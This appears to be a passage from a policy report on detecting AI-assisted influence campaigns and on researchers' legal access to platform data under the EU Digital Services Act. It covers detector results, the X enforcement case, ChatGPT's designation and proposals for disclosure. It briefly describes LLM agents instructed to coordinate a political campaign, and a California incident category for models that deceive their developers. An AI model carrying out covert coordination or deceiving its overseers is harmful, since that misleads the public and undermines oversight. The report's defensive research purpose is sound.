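| Timing | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded posts about a named organisation: 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

As The Regulatory Review argues, a detector that looks for copied text is useless once every channel has its own wording. Shared links and timing can still reveal coordination, but only if the operators keep sharing the same links and posting at the same times. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, and it found campaigns that were half in Russian and half in English as easily as those in one language.

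In the two campaigns with one vague post a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign, even though the scores look respectable. The others were real channels that resembled each other even more than the fake ones did. In the harder of these two campaigns, where each channel restated the rumour in its own voice, a cut-off low enough to catch eight of the ten fake channels also flagged about 17 percent of the real ones, or roughly 32 channels.

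Those errors affected some political sides more than others. At that cut-off, the detector flagged 27 percent of the channels aligned with Iran and none of the Israeli ones. The detector based on similar words had the opposite slant during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, when it flagged 62.5 percent of Israeli channels and 8 percent of Palestinian and Arab ones. Some of these groups are small, with only eight Israeli channels, so the rates are uncertain. But channels that relay the same few sources tend to look coordinated, and a researcher who doesn't check the errors for each political side could accuse mostly one side.

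Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried the detectors in a simulated Telegram, where the same AI model wrote the posts for both the campaign and most of the ordinary channels. Every detector failed. The one that compared meaning scored about 0.6, because the simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times more than the real ones did. The resemblance was partly a flaw in the simulation, but real campaigns could also become harder to spot as more ordinary people let chatbots write their posts.

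AI agents can also leave new traces of coordination. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put 50 AI agents on a simulated social network and told ten of them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, without telling them how to work together. Even when the ten didn't know who their teammates were, their reposts were more similar than those of the other agents (0.28 against 0.11), and so were their texts (0.89 against 0.62). When the researchers revealed the teammates' identities, the share of the ten agents' reposts that went to each other rose from 82 to 96 percent.

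A detector would have a good chance of noticing agents like these. However, they had no instructions to avoid attention, and 50 agents on an artificial network are very different from a few dozen accounts among millions. The experiment shows that AI agents with a common goal can develop the habits that detectors look for, but not that they would do so if their operator had tried to prevent it.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying possibility, in which a group of AI accounts with different voices and schedules pushes one story for months. Each account looks ordinary, and the coordination is visible only across the whole group over a long period. The paper's simulation, with up to 100,000 agents, measured how campaigns reach a simulated audience but did not test detectors. The paper also mentions campaigns in which real people post text that an AI system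 wrote to a central plan, so the accounts would be genuine and only the message would be coordinated.

### What field studies have caught

Researchers who study real platforms have mostly found simpler forms of coordination. The 11 groups in the war tweets that Elmas and colleagues examined relied on reposting the same accounts and copying the same text, even though the tweets date from almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Shared hashtags, links and images produced no pairs above the team's strict cut-off.

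*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) identified groups of accounts from shared hashtag sequences, shared web domains and synchronised posting. Pote and colleagues cite research that found AI-generated voice-overs and split-screen videos promoting political stories on TikTok. They also cite a large network of Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity in the Run-Up to the 2024 U.S. Election* (2024) connected accounts on different platforms by comparing the web addresses they shared. Shared links can reveal coordination even when a campaign rewords its posts, because it must still give people the address of any website it wants them to visit.

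These studies show that networks using AI still leave usable traces, at least sometimes. They can't show how often, because a network that left no traces would not be in them. Supporters of legally required data access expected platform data to reveal networks that don't show up in public data. The Telegram experiment makes that plausible for small, quiet campaigns, but nobody has published a comparison in which separate teams searched public data and a platform's private data for the same campaigns.

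### Signals that only companies hold

Suppose a researcher finds 40 accounts that oppose the gas terminal, repost each other within minutes and make the same four points in different words. That is good evidence that the accounts are acting together, but they could belong to the marketing firm behind Harbour Families or to 40 neighbours who share a group chat.

| Question | What public data can show | Private record that could help answer it |
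|---|---|---|
| Do the accounts act together? | Improbable overlap in posts, links or timing | Contacts and timing that the public can't see |
| Does one operator run them? | Sometimes a slip, such as a reused name or picture | Login addresses and devices, held by the platform |
| Who paid? | At most the name on an ad | Card or bank details, held by platforms and payment firms |
| Which model wrote the text? | Seldom anything reliable | Prompts and answers, held by the AI developer |

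If 36 of the 40 accounts regularly logged in from the same two phones, the neighbours would be an unlikely explanation. A shared network address would be weaker evidence, because everyone in an office or public library may have the same one. *FP-Agent* (2026), which studies how websites can recognise AI agents that browse the web, notes that operators can change their network addresses and their browser fingerprints, the technical details a site uses to recognise a device. A match between accounts is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of one. Payments have similar limits, as the Russian-currency ads of 2016 showed.

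Private records would not settle every case, either. In the campaigns that Olejnik and colleagues describe, real people post centrally written text, so the logins would belong to separate, genuine users. Evidence of organisation would be in messages or payments between the organiser and the volunteers, possibly on a service the platform doesn't run.

A company can also make public data private. The names of the apps used to post, which improved Pote's results, used to be visible with every tweet. They showed that two groups of Internet Research Agency accounts, with no members in common, had spread the same false stories through tools called "masss post4" and "masss post5". In another case, 12 accounts reposted a mix of real news and fake local news outlets through five apps, and the activity of four of those apps rose and fell in the same hours. App names don't depend on how a post is worded,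 so AI-written text would not have hidden them. X no longer shows them publicly, so researchers repeating the analysis on a current campaign would have to get the data from the company.

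## What data can researchers obtain by law?

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to platform data, replacing the voluntary access they lost when X ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. By mid-September 2026, researchers had used it to get some public data, with large gaps, but not yet any non-public data.

### The tools that replaced CrowdTangle

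Researchers who want public posts from Facebook and Instagram now apply for the Meta Content Library. TikTok has a Research API. To find out what these tools omit, Luka Bekavac and Alice Palmieri of the University of St. Gallen ran test accounts that posed as ordinary users during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed sent to these accounts, then asked the two tools for exactly those posts. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, summarise the results:

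| What a researcher might need | What the tools provided |
|---|---|
| All the public posts that users saw | Meta's minimum follower count excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts |
| Posts that the platform later removed | Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, and about twice that share of political posts |
| Stories and live streams | None, because the tools can take four days to load new material and these formats vanish after 24 hours |
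| Labels and technical details | 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok sends to a browser, and 100 of Instagram's 236 |
| Large amounts of data | Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, which the comments on a few viral posts would use up |

The percentages describe what the test accounts saw, so other accounts might produce different figures. But the gaps make influence campaigns harder to find. If the marketing firm behind Harbour Families, the invented residents' group, gave each fake resident an Instagram account with a few dozen followers, Meta's tool would probably leave those accounts out. If TikTok removed the network, its posts would disappear from TikTok's tool as well. The missing fields include labels for AI-generated material, so researchers can't use these tools to count how many posts a platform labelled.

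Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gaps only because they had made their own copy of what users saw. Researchers who rely on the tools alone can't tell how much is missing.

### Applying to a platform for public data

Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform, and a regulator can't apply for them, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator. Applicants must:

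- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can protect personal data
- explain why they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, which include threats to elections and public debate

The platform must then provide access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. Applicants don't have to work at a university or live in the EU, so civil society groups and researchers in London or Washington can also apply.

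Its obvious weakness is that the platform judges applications from people who want to examine it.

### The case against X

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, its ad library was too opaque and unreliable for outsiders to examine possible threats, and X obstructed researchers' access to public data. The obstruction accounted for €40 million of the fine.

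The details became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy of the decision, presenting it as evidence of EU censorship. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), the decision consists mostly of complaints about poor administration. For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later told the Commission that three employees worked on them part-time. X often took more than a month to reply but expected applicants to answer within two weeks. It would ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another.

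In May 2024, X accepted 4.7 percent of applications. Most of the other acceptance figures are blacked out in the published copy, so the overall rate is unknown.

X also interpreted the law narrowly. Marsh and Seiling give the example of a researcher in the US who wants to study covert campaigns by collecting posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that the researcher was outside the EU, that the project examined how people misused X rather than how X worked, and that some of the posts were not about the EU. The Commission rejected all three arguments. Researchers may therefore collect posts about elections around the world if this helps them understand how somebody might target an EU election.

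The Commission also decided that X may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data. These researchers don't need X's permission first, because waiting for it could cause an undue delay. X can still detect and block scraping, and a blocked researcher would then have to prove eligibility to continue.

X argued that some data was too confidential to share. But the access it offered researchers was equivalent to a service it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. Bekavac and Palmieri conclude that data on sale to any customer can't be too sensitive for vetted researchers.

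X then had to submit a plan to end the breaches. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the company promised to give its ad library better search, faster responses, more information about each ad and API access. It also promised to give researchers free access to public data after a quicker check, and to state in its terms that eligible researchers are not contractually barred from scraping.

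The European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, gave its opinion of X's action plan on 15 June 2026. It considered the changes partly adequate but judged the whole plan insufficient because the arrangements for auditing those changes were inadequate. The Commission accepted the plan anyway in mid-July, after clarifying several points. X is now under "enhanced supervision", according to MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026).

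X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. As of early December 2026, three years after the Commission opened its wider investigation of the company, it is too early to judge the results.

The board had good reason to worry about the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri note that auditors under the DSA have mostly checked procedures, and that X changed auditors after receiving a critical report. An auditor could confirm that X has an application form, charges no fee and has rewritten its terms, without checking how many posts are missing from the data. X promised "appropriate volumes of data", but neither X nor the Commission has defined "appropriate". A better audit would repeat the St. Gallen test on X by recording what users see and then requesting the same posts through the API.

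### Suing for access

A researcher whose application fails can also go to court, which may be faster than waiting for the Commission. Shortly before Germany's election in February 2025, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit that studies elections, announced that a Berlin court had ordered X to give it access to all public data. It later lost the case because the court decided it had waited too long to sue. German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who act quickly, usually within a month or two.

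The group tried again for Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, this time setting X strict deadlines. It wanted to look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and foreign interference. The judgment of the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | The group applies for data from 1 January to 30 June 2026 |
| 12 December | X refuses |
| 17 December | The group sues |
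| 23 December | A lower court decides that it has no jurisdiction |
| 17 February 2026 | The appeal court orders X to provide the data |

X had argued that the group was "an activist organisation with political objectives" and not a research institution. The court ruled that Article 40(12) covers civil society organisations, including those with political aims. It also accepted that the group could sue in Berlin, where the group planned to do the research, although X's European company is in Ireland. A lawsuit in Ireland would cost more than most research projects can afford.

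The order took effect immediately, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026). It came 104 days after the application and 54 days before the vote. By then, the group had missed almost seven weeks of the period it wanted to follow in real time.

Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) write in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that this is probably the first time a court anywhere has recognised such a right. They work for the two organisations behind the case, so they have a reason to stress its importance. They acknowledge that other German courts don't have to follow the ruling, and they don't say in their March account whether X delivered the data. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, writes in the guide *Digital Services Act* that the EU's own courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can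 enforce the DSA against a platform.

The order covers posts, their authors and times, likes, reposts, replies, account creation dates and the names of followers, but no private data. This is enough for researchers to look for accounts that behave too much alike.

### Applying to a regulator for non-public data

For private data, researchers need the other route, Article 40(4), which has been open since 28 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

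1. **Application.** The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform is based. A regulator in the researcher's country can give only an initial assessment.
2. **Decision.** The regulator in the platform's country has 80 working days to decide, and can extend the deadline if it gives reasons.
3. **Request to the platform.** If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets a date for access and the conditions. For sensitive data, it may require the researcher to work inside a secure computer system and not take copies away.
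4. **Objections.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information. The regulator has another 15 days to respond. Commercial interests may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.
5. **Mediation.** If the platform still disagrees, it has five working days to request mediation, at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part. If it does, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and the mediation can last another 40. If they don't reach an agreement, the regulator's decision stands.
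6. **Access.** The platform provides the data and the documents needed to understand it.

van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, adds up the main stages to a maximum of 150 working days. That leaves out the 25 working days for requesting mediation and appointing a mediator. With those, the total is about 175, or roughly eight months, before any extension. A platform can also challenge the request in court, as the Irish law firm's guide Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains.

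Most of the work falls on Ireland because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), the Irish regulator is responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the DSA then classed as very large. A delay there holds up research on most of the main social networks.

Applicants also have to request data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called them underdeveloped and superficial in a September 2026 talk. If a platform replies that it doesn't hold a certain kind of data, neither the researcher nor the regulator can easily check whether that is true.

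This route is also open to fewer people than the one for public data, because every applicant must belong to a research organisation, which excludes newspapers and independent investigators. But a university anywhere in the world can apply, and van de Kerkhof worries about universities under political pressure, including in Russia, because the rules give regulators little guidance on how to weigh that risk. Sceptics' fears for users' privacy are reasonable here, though the regulator can require a secure system and end access if a researcher breaks the conditions.

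### The first applications

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on the day the portal opened. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted to know whether paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for some public posts that TikTok's API did not deliver reliably, and for private data such as TikTok's internal moderation guidelines and content that users had reported.

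On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator refused. Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don't succeed*, report that the application failed on five of seven criteria. The regulator was not satisfied with:

- the proof that the applicants qualified as vetted researchers
- their explanation of their independence from commercial interests
- their security and confidentiality measures
- their reasons for requesting this data and this period
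- their account of which results they could publish without exposing personal data

Some of this was avoidable. All the team members worked full-time at universities, but they submitted proof of this in a language that the Irish regulator does not use officially. They had also applied before the regulators published much guidance, though two of them had taken part in a trial of the procedure and so were better prepared than most applicants. The team now advises researchers to treat an application as a legal case that the whole university has to support, with its lawyers and data protection and security staff involved from the start.

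Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer.

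On 16 September, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any application. By then, the standard 80 working days had run out even for applications filed on 19 May. So for each of the 49 applications, regulators must have refused it, extended the deadline or missed the deadline, unless the applicant withdrew. The published figures don't show how many applications fall into each group, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate.

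No approval was publicly known as of early December 2026. Regulators must publish a summary of every request they send to a platform, so the first one should appear on the portal.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Neither country gives researchers a comparable right, though the UK is closer to one. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government set up a data access system for online safety research, but ministers still have to decide who would run it, who would pay and how it would work. The taskforce that Boutopoulou works for proposes to set up its independent data body in stages and wants regulators to publish clearer guidance on scraping in the meantime.

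In the US, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give researchers access to platform data, but Congress has not passed it. The political climate may also discourage researchers. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the House Judiciary Committee published the names of European disinformation researchers and that the US has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA.

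| | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, public data | The platform, subject to the Commission and the courts | In use, with gaps in the data; X has until mid-January to fix its system |
| EU, non-public data | The regulator in the platform's country | No known approval |
| UK | Not settled | Powers exist, but no working system |
| US | The platform | A bill before the Senate |

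British and American academics can use both EU routes, as long as their research helps explain risks in the EU. Someone who studies only a British by-election or a US Senate race has no such right.

### Would the evidence arrive before the vote?

To prove that one operator runs a group of accounts, a vetted researcher would first need the login and device records. The Commission's regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request, including profile information, networks of relationships, what individual users saw, ad prices, and records of content and accounts that the platform moderated. The examples don't include login addresses or devices, but the list is open-ended, so a researcher could still ask for them.

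A platform would probably object that it uses these signals to catch fake accounts, and that sharing them would make the accounts harder to catch. The regulator could respond by setting conditions on access, such as having the platform replace each device and address with a random code and state how many accounts on the whole service had used it. The researcher could then see whether most accounts in a suspicious group used a device that no other account used, without learning whose device it was.

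The bigger problem is time. The Hungarian election shows what would have happened if a researcher had applied on the first possible day and every step had taken as long as the rules allow without an extension:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Researcher applies | 28 October 2025 |
| Regulator sends the request to the platform | About 19 February 2026 |
| Platform asks for changes | 6 March |
| Regulator responds | 21 March |
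| **Election** | **12 April** |
| Mediation begins, if the platform asks for it | Late April |
| Mediation ends | Late June |

A platform that accepted the request at once could have provided the data up to seven weeks before the vote. If it had used every step available, the process would have ended more than two months after the vote. The lawsuit against X over public data, including an appeal, took less time than the regulator was allowed for its first decision.

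The table also assumes that the researcher knew in October what to ask for, but people usually notice suspicious accounts during a campaign. If a researcher found the Harbour Families network 12 weeks before the referendum, the regulator's deadline would fall about four weeks after the vote.

Researchers could avoid some of the delay by applying well before a scheduled election. They would have to describe the accounts by a rule, for example any group that repeatedly posts the same links about the vote within minutes of each other. The regulation doesn't forbid this, but a regulator might find it hard to accept such an open request as necessary and proportionate. The published summary would also name the research topic, platform and data requested, and a campaign's operators could read it.

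Researchers studying a campaign on several platforms would have to apply separately for each one. Both routes cover only services that the Commission has designated as very large, a threshold of 45 million monthly users, or about 10 percent of the EU's population. In August 2026, the Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, so in principle researchers can now request data from an AI developer too.

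The route for non-public data is therefore better suited to examining a campaign after an election than to stopping one before it. A researcher could request a platform's records of the accounts it removed and compare them with its takedown reports to see how many networks the company found but never described. The researcher would still need to act quickly, because a platform can tell the regulator that it no longer has the data. If it had already deleted the login records, the researcher could not get them by any legal route.

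## Which disclosure rules would let outsiders audit AI misuse?

Outsiders can audit how a company deals with influence campaigns only if they can check its claims independently. An auditor would have five main questions, and answering each requires a different record.

| Question | Record needed | Who holds it | What the law requires in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many campaigns were there? | The number of cases each company opened, confirmed and dropped, with account lists that outsiders can match | Platforms and AI developers | Nothing; companies choose which cases to publish |
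| Who ran them? | The payer's verified identity, and the logins and devices behind the accounts | Platforms and payment firms | EU ad libraries must name the sponsor and payer, but platforms need only make reasonable efforts to get the names right. Taiwan and Singapore make platforms verify advertisers. In the EU, vetted researchers can request account data |
| What did they use AI for? | Prompts and answers, and marks inside files | AI developers | The EU requires marks in AI output, but no law makes developers publish records of misuse |
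| How many people did they reach? | Views of ads and posts, including removed ones | Platforms | EU ad libraries must show each ad's reach for a year; platforms don't have to publish the reach of a removed network's posts |
| Did the company's response work? | Dates of detection and removal, views before removal, successful appeals, accounts that came back | Platforms and AI developers | The largest services in the EU must assess their risks and undergo a yearly audit, but not campaign by campaign |

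Under these laws, an auditor investigating Harbour Families, the invented residents' group, would have one reliable figure, the 200,000 people its ad reached. Nearly everything else would depend on what the marketing firm declared or a company decided to publish.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. Previously, only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were in the category, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026).

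Under the DSA, a search engine must let users search "in principle, all websites" and get results "in any format", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. ChatGPT can search the web and write up what it finds, so the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies. It also exceeds the size threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Lorente and Gardhouse's *Between search and platform* (2026) gives a figure of 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025, and the figure had reached 159.1 million by the time of the designation.

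OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties. It must assess the risks ChatGPT poses to elections, public security and other public interests, and take steps to reduce them. It must repeat this assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). It must also undergo an independent audit every year, though companies choose their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. The maximum fine is 6 percent of global annual turnover, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a guide by the law firm Burges Salmon.

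ChatGPT will also need an ad library. OpenAI began showing ads in 31 European countries on 24 August, a week before the designation. People on the free and low-cost Go plans see them as sponsored cards beneath the chatbot's answers. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where an ad would be relevant. Article 39 requires the library to show the main criteria for aiming an ad at particular groups of people. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks OpenAI may refuse to publish the hints on the grounds that they describe conversations, not people, and wants the Commission to settle the point in guidelines.

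If OpenAI accepted an ad from Harbour Families, the marketing firm could ask for it to appear beside conversations about gas leaks or a child's asthma. An ad library that left out these requests would show the ad and its reach, but an auditor could not tell that the firm had sought out worried parents.

### Could researchers see the records of misuse?

An auditor would most like to see OpenAI's files on the accounts it has banned. From January, vetted researchers can in principle request non-public data about ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether the designation covers those files.

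However, the designation is based on web search. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has confirmed that its published EU user figures count only ChatGPT's use in search. The operators in its takedown reports mostly used ChatGPT to write comments, translate text and polish reports, much of which needs no search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of queries. If the duties covered only those, more than half of all queries would fall outside them.

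Experts disagree about how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Before the designation, Joan Barata, a visiting professor at Católica University in Porto, said that only some of ChatGPT's features "can be strictly considered as search", according to Inside Telecom's *Europe’s Digital Dilemma and the Long Road to Regulating ChatGPT*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service. However, they see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess.

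Researchers can reasonably argue that the DSA lets them request data on covert campaigns that write their comments with ChatGPT. The law covers research into the systemic risks it lists, which include risks from "the use made of" a service, in the passage that Peers quotes. The Commission disagreed when X argued that researchers could study only how X worked and not how people misused it. OpenAI could still reply that the service in question is the search function, and nobody has yet tested that reply before a regulator or a court.

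Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is also partly an online platform, because users can publish custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions, which other users can search for and open. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a platform too, the argument about search would matter less. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use custom GPTs, so outsiders can't tell whether that part of ChatGPT passes the threshold.

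The route for public data won't help much, because ordinary ChatGPT conversations are private. Users can share a conversation through a link, but ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations. A researcher could perhaps collect the public custom GPTs, but an influence campaign has little reason to publish one.

Vetted access will also be slow. Ireland's regulator would decide on applications, because OpenAI's EU company is in Dublin. If a researcher applied in the first week of January and the regulator took its full 80 working days, the decision would come around the end of April. In Germany, applicants withdrew six of the eight applications that the regulator had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. Katrin Weller said on 16 September that regulators had approved no applications. Vermeulen and Lemoine had written twelve days earlier that the research group AlgorithmWatch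 was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries, but it had probably only applied.

Some of the evidence may disappear before researchers get access to it. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, according to Lorente and Gardhouse, so researchers would do better to ask for the case files that OpenAI's investigators saved when they banned an account.

### What AI laws make developers report

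The designation covers only ChatGPT, so Anthropic, for example, has no similar duty. Some newer laws require a wider range of AI developers to report serious incidents, but none of the three main ones clearly covers an influence campaign.

California's law applies to companies that train the largest models. The text of the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Such an incident involves one of the following:

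- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- stolen or altered model weights (the trained parameters of a model) that lead to death or injury
- a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. The fake recording about La Paz's water supply would not qualify, because even if a false rumour injured many people, the operators of such campaigns direct the work themselves.

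Even if the law covered campaigns, the public would learn little, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary, but with only anonymised and aggregated information.

New York copied most of this. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions and also keeps the reports confidential, but cuts the deadline to 72 hours. The first public summary is due in 2028. New York adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a fake story that wiped $1 billion off a company's market value would not reach the threshold through that loss alone.

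The EU's AI Act comes closest to letting outsiders audit AI misuse. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Act. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, counts infringements of EU laws "intended to protect fundamental rights" as serious incidents, which signatories must report within 15 days.

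Developers might have to report a few influence campaigns. OpenAI described a Chinese operation that published dissidents' personal details. If a chatbot helped make a similar site that exposed people living in the EU, its developer might have to report a breach of data protection law. The Burke Institute's copied articles would probably not count. The Commission's draft guidance doesn't settle the question because it covers only high-risk systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

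The code also requires developers to assess whether their models could be used for harmful manipulation, one of four risks they must always consider, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But this assessment does not require them to count or describe the campaigns that used their models.

### Better ad libraries

Of the seven proposals that follow, keeping removed ads and publishing case totals look cheapest, because the companies already hold the information.

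The first proposal is a library of all ads, including removed ones. Article 39 now requires platforms to delete the content and sponsor of removed ads. Lawmakers could keep that rule for illegal ads, such as scams that might still deceive people, but give researchers access to them in a restricted file. Ads that broke only the platform's rules could stay public, with a note giving the date and reason for removal.

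Storing text and pictures costs little, and Facebook did it for US political ads in 2018. Deciding which removed ads are illegal would cost more. Platforms might also object to publishing their customers' details, but courts have mostly rejected that argument so far. Amazon won a temporary delay in publishing advertiser information, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned it, as Peers notes, and the courts dismissed similar requests from pornography sites. Auditors would gain most from this change, but it would also please those who think disclosure mainly needs enforcement, since anyone could see how long a banned ad had run before the platform acted.

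Verifying who pays for ads would help outsiders identify who ran a campaign. The platform would check an identity document or company record before accepting an ad, and the ad library would show the verified name. Evidence from Taiwan, Singapore and Cyprus suggests that such checks reduce abuse. However, Meta's system showed some of the ads blocked in Taiwan to people in other countries, so verification would work best if many countries required it at the same time.

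Meta expected worldwide identity checks on advertisers to cost it billions of dollars. The checks would also burden small advertisers and could remove the anonymity that protects people who fear their own government. The ad library could name organisations but show only the country for individuals, though the platform would still hold the individuals' names.

The US has a voluntary version, as the Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write a special rule for AI in ads. *The AI Election Ad Surge* (Sridhar, 2026) recommends the ad industry's own principles, which cover the sponsor's identity, provenance and durable records. A purple icon on each ad can lead viewers to verified information about the sponsor. That would make honest campaigns easier to study, but a covert advertiser can leave the icon off.

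Compulsory verification would satisfy people who want stronger enforcement and partly satisfy the auditors. It would not have revealed the government behind Harbour Families, because the marketing firm could have registered a real company with that name. But an investigator would at least have had a company record with directors and an address.

Auditors could measure enforcement directly by planting test ads, extending what Indicator did with its labelled test posts. They would buy ads, some of them political and undeclared, and record whether the platform caught them. Because they would know exactly who paid, what each ad showed and when it ran, they could also check every field in the ad's library entry.

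If a platform caught about 22 percent of undeclared political ads, as Facebook did in the audit by Le Pochat and colleagues, an auditor would need only 260 test ads to measure that rate to within about five percentage points. The auditor would also need ordinary ads, perhaps for boilers, to see how often the platform flagged those by mistake.

This method uses no personal data, so it avoids the main objection to most other audits. But it would show undeclared political ads to real voters and break the platform's rules, so a regulator would have to authorise it and approve the content. The auditor could withdraw each ad after the platform accepted it but before anyone saw it. That would avoid the harm, but it would test only the platform's first check and not its later searches.

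The regulator should also choose the auditor. The DSA's yearly audits could already include test ads, but the audited company picks and pays the auditor. A platform that knew which accounts belonged to the auditor might treat those accounts with special care, and Meta's staff in Japan have closely studied the people who check on the company. Test ads also imitate only the tricks an auditor has thought of, so a good score would not prove the platform catches skilled operators.

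### Takedown reports that outsiders can compare

Companies could supply the totals missing from their takedown reports by adopting a common form that software can read. For each campaign, the form would list the dates, countries, platforms, number of accounts, views before removal, AI tools used and confidence in the attribution. Each report would also include how many cases the company opened, confirmed, dropped and published during the reporting period, and how many banned users won an appeal.

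The Commission's template for reporting serious incidents, based on the code of practice, is a partial model for reports on influence campaigns. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its nine fields, including the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and any patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to be frank. The firm also suggests that the template should say whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A form for influence campaigns would need this too, because an attribution can change after publication.

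Publishing every confirmed case would also improve estimates of how many campaigns exist. In the earlier capture-recapture example, the company's full list of 40 networks and the outsiders' list of 30 had 12 in common, which gave an estimate of 100. If the company published only its ten most striking cases, perhaps six would also be on the outsiders' list, because outsiders are more likely to notice striking cases. The estimate would then fall to (10 × 30) / 6 = 50. A random ten would have about three matches, which would keep the estimate at about 100.

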